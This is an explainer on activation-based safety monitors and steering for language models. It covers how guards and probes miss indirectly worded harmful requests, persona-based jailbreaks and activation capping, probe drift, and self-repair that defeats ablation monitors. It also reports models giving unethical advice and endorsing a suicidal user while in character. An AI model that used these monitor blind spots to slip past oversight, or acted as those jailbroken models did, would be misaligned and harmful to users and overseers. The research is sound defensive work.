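Anthropic compares its probe's readings to "Claude's gut intuitions", which suggests that the model acts on whatever the probe measures. However, a probe can be accurate even if the model does not act on what it measures.

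Suppose a model has two neurons that become active whenever a request is harmful. The model refuses if the first neuron is active, and nothing later in the network uses the second. A probe on the second neuron predicts every refusal. If a researcher sets that neuron to zero, the probe's reading changes but the model still refuses. Setting the first neuron to zero instead makes the model answer, while the probe still predicts a refusal.

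The two neurons are always active together in ordinary use, so only an intervention can distinguish them. An alarm needs only this correlation and works until it breaks, which can happen if users phrase their requests in ways that the training data did not include. Steering, however, requires a component that the model actually uses.

### A guard that followed blunt wording

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested the effect of wording directly. The September study took 647 harmful requests and wrote each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. It measured how often the model Gemma 4 31B answered at least once in eight attempts, and how often different monitors flagged the request. Two of the monitors were *guards*, language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe:

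| | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the model answered | 340 | 71 | 12 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Flagged by Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| Flagged by a linear probe on the model's activations | 43% | 79% | 94% |

The monitors were therefore weakest on the requests the model was most likely to answer. Among the indirect requests, the linear probe caught 67% of those the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. Because the model refuses some harmful requests anyway, a monitor's score on a list of harmful requests can greatly overstate how many dangerous failures it catches. Indirect requests also led to harmful answers. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, both judges rated at least one answer harmful.

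Karne then intervened inside Qwen3Guard. Half of the requests supplied a direction, the average change in the guard's activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. Karne added this change to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, without altering the text:

| Size of change | Blunt direction | Same, with harm direction removed | Blunt direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
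|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| One fifth | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| Half | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| Full | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The figures are the share of requests that the guard flagged, among those Gemma had answered. Making the activations look blunter was enough to change the verdict, and a direction learned from harmless requests worked nearly as well. This is much stronger evidence that bluntness itself affects this guard's verdict than a correlation would be. Harm may still play a role, since the guard may represent it along other directions too. Karne did not run the steering test on the activation probes, so the evidence that the probes respond to wording is only correlational.

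Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that GAVEL resists disguised requests because it monitors internal states rather than surface text. In their tests, it kept working when harmless chat diluted the harmful content. But Karne's results show that wording can still affect a monitor that reads activations.

Training can reduce the problem. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of harmful requests, it detected 98% of the indirect requests that the model answers, up from 24%. It also began flagging 16% of indirectly worded harmless requests, because the only indirectly worded examples in its training were harmful. Adding three versions of harmless requests to the training reduced this to 1.1%, but detection fell to 89%. The retrained guard still flagged about 9% of harmless requests containing words such as "kill", up from 0.4%.

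### What the model's own computations add

A model computes its activations from its input, so in principle they contain no information that the full input lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves this for a monitor that sees everything the model sees and can use any decision rule. A probe may still help in practice because the model has already done computation that a small text classifier would have to repeat.

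Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured this advantage in October. They asked language models to judge whether someone in a story was in the wrong, and added a hint from the user about the answer. A monitor then had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Some monitors used the activations from the original run. Others used activations that the same model produced when it processed an altered version of the conversation:

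| Activations from | AUROC, Qwen3-14B | AUROC, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| The same text inside a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| The same conversation with an extra instruction at the start | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| The original run | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Across all the models and both tasks tested, using the original computations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. AUROC fell much more without the exact words than without the original computations. The original computations helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, and every monitor did worse on those cases. The models chose between two answers without writing out any reasoning, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in long tasks.

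### Neurons as units to monitor

GAVEL and the probes described here combine the activity of many neurons, which makes it hard to see what a reading consists of. Like Arora and colleagues' study, two papers from late 2026 support using single neurons instead. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one treats positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

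If a neuron has one clear function, a safety rule could refer to it, and engineers could check what it does by changing its value. But it may still be a poor detector of a concept, because other neurons can represent the same concept when that neuron is inactive.

### From scores to alarm policies

Researchers usually report AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a monitor in use has one threshold and a limit on false alarms. Gao's October study shows how much AUROC can differ from performance under those conditions. If 94 out of 100 harmless cases score 1, the other six score 10 or more, and every harmful case scores 5, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags 6% of harmless cases, so a monitor limited to 5% false alarms catches no harmful cases.

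In one test, a monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out a planted instruction it had read in a tool's output. One version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold for 5% false alarms. On a different task, recognising high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of those requests. Its threshold was stricter than necessary, producing false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless requests.

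A limit on false alarms also has to specify whether it applies to each check or to each task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an agent's task involves 10 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. With 20 checks it is 64%. A developer who measures false alarms per check may therefore interrupt a large share of harmless tasks.

Setting a threshold reliably requires enough harmless examples. The strictest simple method is to use the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases as the threshold. The chance that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it is then at most 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. This bound falls below 5% only when *m* is at least 59. If the limit on harmless cases above the threshold is 0.05% instead, like the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, *m* must be about 5,990. One of Gao's four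 tests had only 23 harmless cases, so Gao's method set no threshold.

Even with enough examples, a threshold reliably limits false alarms only if future cases resemble those examples. In the test with planted instructions, Gao set thresholds for at most 10% false alarms, but the two main activation-based monitors produced 18.7% and 20%. Chance would rarely cause such a large difference, so the harmless cases in the test probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

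### Probes that go out of date

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small language models and kept them unchanged while updating the models in 12 ways. The June benchmark counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop:

| Update | Share of probes with a large drop | Share with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing numbers less precisely) | 1–3% | 0% |
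| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of probes for whether the model should refuse a request. AUROC can understate the damage. Probes for harmful requests typically lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

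Fine-tuning usually moved the information rather than destroying it. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Suppose, for example, that activity in one neuron indicates personal information, and fine-tuning shifts that activity to another neuron. The old probe still reads the first neuron, so it no longer detects the information, although the model still represents it.

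Duan repaired probes without new labels. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map that converts the new model's activations into the old model's, and applies the unchanged probe to the result. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all 111. A case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, but probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level.

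These AUROC results cannot show whether the old threshold still gives the same number of false alarms, so even a repaired probe needs recalibrating.

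## Keeping a language model's activations within a range

Activation capping changes a language model's activations, whereas the probes in the previous section only read them. It keeps activity along a chosen direction from falling below a set minimum. Christina Lu and colleagues developed it in *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) to stop models from slipping out of their usual character.

Companies train language models to answer as a helpful assistant. But the models first learned to predict text by all kinds of authors, so they can play many other characters. Some users exploit this with a *persona-based jailbreak*, in which they tell the model to play a character such as an extremist or a crooked trader, then ask questions that the assistant would refuse to answer.

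### Computing the Assistant Axis

The direction is a difference between two averages. Lu and colleagues computed it for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. The model answered 240 questions in each role, with five different wordings of the role's instructions.
2. Another language model picked out the responses that fully played the role.
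3. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over every token of those responses. They then averaged the results across roles.
4. They also averaged the activations from the model's ordinary responses to the same questions, and subtracted the average for the roles.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (5, 4) in ordinary responses and (2, 0) in role-play. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). This direction is the *Assistant Axis* for that layer, and high activity along it means the model is close to its usual character.

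The direction along which the roles differ most from one another provides a check on this method. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. But capping along this direction reduced harmful responses less than capping along the Assistant Axis did, and in a related Llama model the direction did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

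Steering showed that the axis affects behaviour as well as correlating with it. Qwen normally gives its real name when asked for it while playing a debugger. With its activations pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience. Pushing activations towards the assistant end made all three models give fewer harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks.

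### What moves a conversation along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested when models drift by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, typically after a user confided something painful or pressed the model to say what it is like to be an AI.

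A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message, whose content predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous response. Ordinary questions can therefore bring a model back to the assistant's range. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After several requests for plain explanations, it had returned to that range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

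Leaving the assistant end does not always lead to harm. The researchers started conversations in many roles and then asked harmful questions. Across the three models, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Responses at the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

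Long coding sessions may be less stable than these short ones. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software or did similar work, some of them thousands of steps long. They gave models part of a session and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. In the main test, 17 of 23 models answered noticeably less like an assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length, for example by naming a favourite language instead of saying they had no preferences. The change appeared early and did not build up. Its average size over all 57 sessions is uncertain, because language models from different companies scored the answers differently.

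### The capping rule

At each capped layer, the method applies the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the layer's list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the minimum. The product *h*·*v* is the activity along the axis, also called the *projection*. Let *τ* be 4:

- **If the projection is 1.5,** then 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, which is less than zero. Subtracting −2.5*v* means adding 2.5*v*, which raises the projection to 4.
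- **If the projection is 6,** then 6 − 4 = 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

Replacing "min" with "max" sets a maximum for the projection instead of a minimum. Using both would keep the projection within a range, but Lu and colleagues used only the minimum.

The next table applies the rule to the two-neuron layer. The third column gives the activity at right angles to the axis, along (0.8, −0.6).

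| Activations before | Projection before | Activity at right angles | Activations after | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| (3.4, 1.2) | 3 | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| (5.2, 3.6) | 6 | 2 | (5.2, 3.6) | 6 |

### What a cap does to cause and effect

Later layers receive (4, 2) whether the original projection was 1.5 or 3, so whatever made the projections differ can no longer affect those layers through this coordinate. The toy car's monitor likewise turned proposals of 2 and 3 squares into 0. Above the threshold, differences along the axis have the same effect as before. The cap never changes the activity at right angles to the axis.

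However, a real layer has thousands of neurons, and so thousands of directions at right angles to the axis, some of which may also carry information about the character the model is playing. If the activity at right angles had been 2 in the first row and 3 in the second, the two cases would still differ after capping, and later layers could respond to the difference. The cap is therefore sound for the rule "the projection is at least 4", which it enforces exactly at that layer, but not for the rule "the model behaves like an assistant".

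An experiment by Ding and colleagues shows that correcting a model's projection on the Assistant Axis can leave its behaviour uncorrected. Part of a coding session had lowered Qwen 3 32B's projection on the axis. They added activity along the axis at layer 32, and the projection returned towards its normal value. The model's answers did not become more assistant-like, and their scores fell slightly. Ding and colleagues added a fixed amount at one layer instead of capping activations at several, so the result doesn't show that capping would fail on the same task.

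### Why several layers

Lu and colleagues report that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They compared blocks of 4, 8 and 16 neighbouring layers in Qwen, and of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama. The best trade-off between safety and ability came from capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, in the middle to late part of each network, so a wider block was not always better. They do not explain these results, and the explanations that follow are conjecture.

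Later layers might undo the change, because each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on. Suppose a cap at layer 46 raises the projection to 4, but layer 47 still receives signs of the role through other directions and adds −3 along the axis. The projection then falls back to 1, unless a cap at layer 47 raises it again.

Another possibility is that a single cap covers too little. The researchers computed a separate axis for each layer, and these axes may point in different directions. Capping activations along layer 46's axis could therefore leave them low along layer 50's axis.

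Capping one layer and measuring the projections at later layers would help distinguish these explanations. If later layers undo the change, activity along the capped direction should fall again. If the axes differ, activity could stay high along the capped direction but remain low along those of later layers.

### Setting the threshold and measuring the effect

To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues looked at the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the ordinary assistant and some in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best trade-off. The average ordinary response also lies near that value, so the cap probably takes effect fairly often. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, close to half of them would fall below the threshold and receive at least a small correction.

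The best settings capped layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Performance did not drop on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised a few scores. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the effect on new prompts could be somewhat smaller.

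Many attacks still worked. In earlier tests without a cap, 65–89% of the jailbreaks produced a harmful response, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would leave 26–35%. When the researchers asked the harmful questions without a jailbreak, only 0.5–4.5% of the responses were harmful, so capping only partly restored the models' normal behaviour.

The four benchmarks also don't measure how well the model plays a character when the user has a good reason to ask for one, which is the ability a cap seems most likely to damage. For example, a novelist who wants a convincing villain needs the model to move away from the assistant end.

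### Replayed conversations

The researchers also resent the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with the cap on. Qwen still played the inside-information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, it had encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user said their family was worried. With the cap, it answered more cautiously and suggested healthier behaviour.

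The other two cases involved users in distress. Qwen had promised to be one user's only companion, and Llama had endorsed another's wish to leave the world behind. The capped models still offered support but encouraged both users to turn to other people, and Llama's replies treated the suicidal messages as a sign of serious distress.

These cases are encouraging, but they are few, and humans or language models playing a part wrote the user's messages. The replays also kept those messages fixed, though a user who received the capped model's first answer might have written something quite different next. That could change the results, because the latest message has the most effect on a model's position on the axis.

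Lu and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models or any of the most capable models of the time, and they ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off. They took the jailbreaks from an existing collection, so the results don't show how well a cap would withstand prompts designed to get around it.

### Thresholds set in English

The original threshold came from English responses. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris computed an Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages and found that the English threshold does not transfer to the other 30. At layers 46–53, the model's average ordinary response is above the threshold in English but below it in every other language.

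A cap set in English would therefore alter ordinary responses in every other language, generally most in those with little text on the web. Suppose the threshold is 4, and ordinary responses average 4.5 in English and 2 in another language. The cap would leave the average English response unchanged but add 2 to the average response in the other language, even if nothing was wrong with it. Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in other languages, so their study doesn't show whether the extra correction makes answers safer, worse or both.

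The axis's direction also differs between languages. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. The English axis's similarity to the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate computations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. Raising activity by 1 along the English axis therefore raises it by only 0.378 along the Swahili axis.

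This made only a small difference when Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while giving it a persona-based jailbreak. Steering away from the assistant end along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English axis. With strong steering towards the assistant, the two axes worked about equally well. The threshold may be the more serious problem, and they suggest calibrating it separately for each language. A monitor would then have to detect the language, as the delivery robot's monitor had to detect the curvature of the robot's path. It would also need a rule for conversations that mix languages.

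The study used machine translations that no native speakers checked, and language models judged the responses. Errors in either the translations or the judgments could be more common in languages with less text, where the largest differences appeared.

### A learned trigger in place of a fixed threshold

A cap responds to a single number. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, use a learned detector to decide when to intervene and a learned correction to change what happens next. Their September system is for models that take both images and text. It leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that it can switch on and off:

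1. Before the model produces each token, the detector reads the activations of the final layer and estimates the probability that the response is about to become unsafe.
2. If the estimate is above 0.8, the adapter switches on in the middle five layers. It stays on for eight tokens and steers the response towards a refusal or a safe answer.
3. Another estimate above 0.8 restarts the count. Otherwise the adapter switches off, and the original model continues.

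The detector reads the last layer, so the model has already computed the current token's probabilities by the time the detector has an estimate, and the adapter can only affect the next token. Ma and colleagues allow for this delay by training the detector to recognise the point just before the first risky token. Capping avoids the delay because it reads and changes the same activations at the same layer.

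They compared SafeRI with an adapter that was always on. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, the average scores were:

| | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 67.64 |
| Adapter always on | 89.41 | 60.44 |

SafeRI achieved about four fifths of the always-on adapter's safety gain with a small fraction of its loss in general ability. The result was less clear in other models. Qwen3.5-4B lost 1.47 points of general ability with SafeRI, but over nine points with the adapter always on. SafeRI also helped little against an automated attack that keeps rewriting its request. After ten attempts, the attack succeeded 24.06% of the time, compared with 25.31% without SafeRI.

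Ma and colleagues looked at what the model was writing when the adapter first switched on in each response. Between 3.87% and 7.95% of these activations were false, meaning the text was harmless. These figures come from safety benchmarks, where most requests are risky. In ordinary use, false activations could easily outnumber correct ones. A false activation does less damage than a filter's wrongful refusal, though, because the adapter can switch off again after eight tokens.

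A cap has no classifier, so it cannot misfire in this sense, but it can still correct a harmless response, like the novelist's villain. Its correction equals the shortfall below the threshold, so a projection just under the threshold changes very little. SafeRI's adapter is either on or off, so an estimate of 0.81 triggers it as fully as one of 0.99. However, the adapter can learn to respond to unsafe text that has no particular connection with the Assistant Axis.

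### Side effects of steering on safety

Capping activations along one direction can affect other concepts, even though it leaves every direction at right angles to that one unchanged. In the two-neuron example, the cap changed (2.5, 0) to (4, 2), raising the first neuron's activity by 1.5. The cap therefore makes refusals more likely if high activity in that neuron makes the model refuse harmful requests, and less likely if it makes the model comply.

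Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). They steered six models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy, and tested them with simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, the jailbreaks' success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The trait's meaning poorly predicted its effect. For instance, steering towards a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak.

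A vector's overlap with the model's *refusal direction*, along which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, predicted the vector's effect on jailbreaks much better. In five of the six models, vectors that pointed against this direction made jailbreaks more successful, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the effect on jailbreaks shrank, which is evidence that the overlap was a cause.

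In this research, the method most similar to capping makes models answer in JSON, a standard data format. It sets the activity along a "JSON direction" to the average value for prompts that request the format. A cap makes the same kind of change, but only when the activity is too low. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the JSON method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, but the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers without a jailbreak rose from 0% to 11.5%.

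A data format has nothing to do with safety, but Xiong and colleagues think it had this effect because refusal depends largely on the first few words of a response. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that starts with a curly bracket tends to fill in the data. In two other models, they found that steering changed the predicted words most at the beginning of the response, which fits this explanation. All the models they tested are small and old by 2026 standards.

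Steering can also spread harmful behaviour beyond one subject. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes vectors made by subtracting a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations after it. Adding these vectors to the original model made it misbehave on unrelated tasks, and its harmful answers were more actionable than the fine-tuned model's.

These results don't show that capping along the Assistant Axis weakens refusals. Such capping pushes models towards the end where harmful answers are rare, and steering the same way slightly increased refusals in some of them. Caps along other directions, such as one meant to keep a model cheerful or brief, are more likely to weaken refusals. Xiong and colleagues recommend safety tests with and without the steering, repeated whenever developers change its direction, layers or strength. In a preliminary experiment,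 they added harmful prompts to the data used to compute a steering vector for compliance, and the resulting vector damaged safety less.

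## Language models that recover from changes to their activations

A cap or a steering vector changes activations at a few chosen layers, but the rest of the network can partly undo the change. A model may produce text affected by the change and then correct itself in the text that follows. Later layers may also compensate while the model computes a single token, which leaves no sign in the text.

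### Restarts under continued steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while raising activity along a direction for body positions. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and, with the steering still on, gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability that included a stray reference to a law of optics.

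The directions came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call each direction a *feature*. Many features are active mainly for one recognisable subject, such as cooking terms, so researchers can label them and use them to steer the model.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers wrote 38 "explain how" questions on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping.
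2. For each answer, they picked a random feature unrelated to the question and added it to the activations at every token. They set its strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average.
3. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started again. It scored each attempt on how well it answered the question.

Llama 3.3 70B started its answer over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first, so about half of the restarts helped. Four smaller models improved after a restart in under 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Restarts were most common at medium steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced gibberish. Steering with directions computed from Wikipedia articles gave a similar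 rate, 3.6% of 278 answers, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

### Detecting the error and staying on topic

A model might restart its answer because it detects the change to its activations, or only because it reads its own off-topic text. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers and had the same model continue them as its own, without steering. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts helped. Under steering, on comparable questions, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

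That leaves the question of how the model stays on topic after the restart. Its new, relevant sentences might be enough, since a language model tends to continue whatever it has just written. The researchers tested this with 447 answers that had recovered, using a separate relevance score:

| Steered text | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Written with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Written after a relevant passage from an unsteered model | 30.4 |
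| Written after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The relevant passage was as long as the text after the restart but produced only about half the improvement. The wording of a correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, or the restart may engage other mechanisms inside the network. The real gap is probably smaller, because the 447 answers were chosen for having improved after a restart, while the other continuations were not selected for quality.

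### Changing how often the model restarts

The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to other questions. Setting these features to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the share of answers that improved from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 random features with similar activity did not lower the share of improved answers, which was 4.2%. On 20 new questions, removing the original 26 reduced successful recoveries by 30–45%.

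These features therefore help cause restarts, but most restarts happened without them. Only about half of the features were more active in off-topic text than in relevant text, and removing those reduced recoveries about as much as removing the others, so the features are not simply error detectors.

Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic had a much larger effect. The model restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%, so about half of the restarts still helped. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts, but didn't make a restart more likely to help.

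### What this means for steering as a safety measure

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this recovery could protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but could also undo steering that developers add for safety. They tested features that pushed answers towards irrelevant subjects, not safety steering, and they left out abstract features because models rarely treat steering along those as abnormal. Directions for honesty or refusal are abstract, and a steered refusal may read as a sensible answer, so it might cause few restarts.

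The count also excludes cases where a model gradually returned to the question without an explicit restart. The researchers tried a second judge for these gradual recoveries but dropped it because a human gave an average of only 3.3 to answers the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10. So the 3.8% is not an estimate of how often steering fails. The researchers had also chosen the steering layer for Llama 3.3 70B partly because it gave clearer restarts. They tested five models from two families, so they could not tell whether that model's higher rate came from its size, design or training.

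A developer who steers a model for safety should test the steered model with the prompts it will receive in use. An instruction to stay on task, which is common in ordinary products, roughly quadrupled the restart rate here.

### Self-repair within a single computation

In *self-repair*, a model recovers silently. When researchers remove a component, usually by replacing its output, later components make up for part of the loss.

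In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this kind of recovery after the monster that grew new heads. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind as it completed factual sentences, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's leading answer, and some late layers that normally suppress that answer did so less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of what was lost.

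Earlier researchers had suspected that *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the recovery, but this model was trained without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in several models after removing single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The self-repair was noisy and incomplete.

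Self-repair makes it hard to measure what a component does. Suppose two paths, A and B, add up to a network's output. A normally supplies 10 and B supplies nothing, but if A is gone, B supplies 7:

| Removed | From A | From B | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Removing A alone suggests that it contributes 3, although it normally supplies the entire output, and removing B alone suggests that it does nothing. Their roles become clear only when both are removed.

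Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a case in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are responsible for much of this behavior, and the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

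Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main components are working. Their method therefore removes each candidate once with the main heads in place and once without them, and looks for candidates whose removal has a larger effect in the second case. It separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did not reveal the backups, although it did similar damage. However, researchers must know the main components before they can use the method.

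*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond backups, because a component's measured effect usually includes an interaction with the rest of the model's activity. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads hurt performance on the task with names less than replacing only the 26 heads known to carry it out. The interaction tends to grow with the distance between the normal activations and the substituted ones, so it affects measurements less when the changes are small. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that experiments at a single site cannot in general show whether a head would have the same effect after a change elsewhere.

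### A monitor that disables one component

If the output in the two-path example is the strength of a harmful response, and the model gives that response whenever the total exceeds 5, then a monitor that disables A does not prevent it, because the total only falls from 10 to 7. The monitor cannot detect this failure from its reading of A, which is zero as intended.

The developers might not even have chosen to monitor A, since it scored only 3 in their tests. To avoid both mistakes, they have to measure the behaviour itself with the monitor on and search for backups while A is disabled.

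### Backups or standing counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "self-repair" is usually an opposition already present in the network before the damage, although the name suggests a response to it.

Suppose A supplies 10 and a counterweight C always supplies 4 − 0.7 × A. Normally C supplies −3, so the output is 7. Without A, C supplies 4, so the output is 4. The output again falls by only 3, but C has followed the same rule throughout.

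Reducing A gradually can distinguish the two explanations, because a dormant backup would do nothing until A fell below some level, while a counterweight would change in proportion to the reduction. Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened and reversed the signal in these neurons step by step, and measured 81 neurons and directions later in the model. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The model's weights alone gave a fair indication of which components would respond most.

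This test covered one task and one token of the answer, and the researchers had selected components with a readable connection to truth or falsehood. On GPT-2's task with names, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights. The other three may be dormant backups.

This difference matters when setting a monitor's strength. With the counterweight C, lowering A by 1 lowers the output by only 0.3, so the monitor has to lower A more than three times as much as A's own contribution suggests. With a dormant backup, small reductions in A have their full effect on the output, but larger reductions suddenly become less effective.

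### Activations that never occur in normal use

Making larger changes to activations has its own risk. Suppose a neuron's value is 8 for true statements and 6 for false ones. A researcher might try to remove this information by setting the neuron to 0, but the neutral value is 7. Setting it to 0 moves it in the "false" direction, seven times as far from neutral as a false statement would. Ahmad and colleagues show that common ways of removing a component often have uncontrolled effects like this, which differ from prompt to prompt.

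A network may do things in such a state that it never does otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network receives four numbers, computes three hidden units from them, and answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero:

| Input | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of A | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
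| Second kind of A | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Either kind of B | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First kind of B, plus the average difference between A and B | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

Adding the average difference changes the answer to "A" as intended, but it does so through the third unit, which no normal input activates. The experiment therefore shows that the change can control the answer, but not how the network normally recognises an A.

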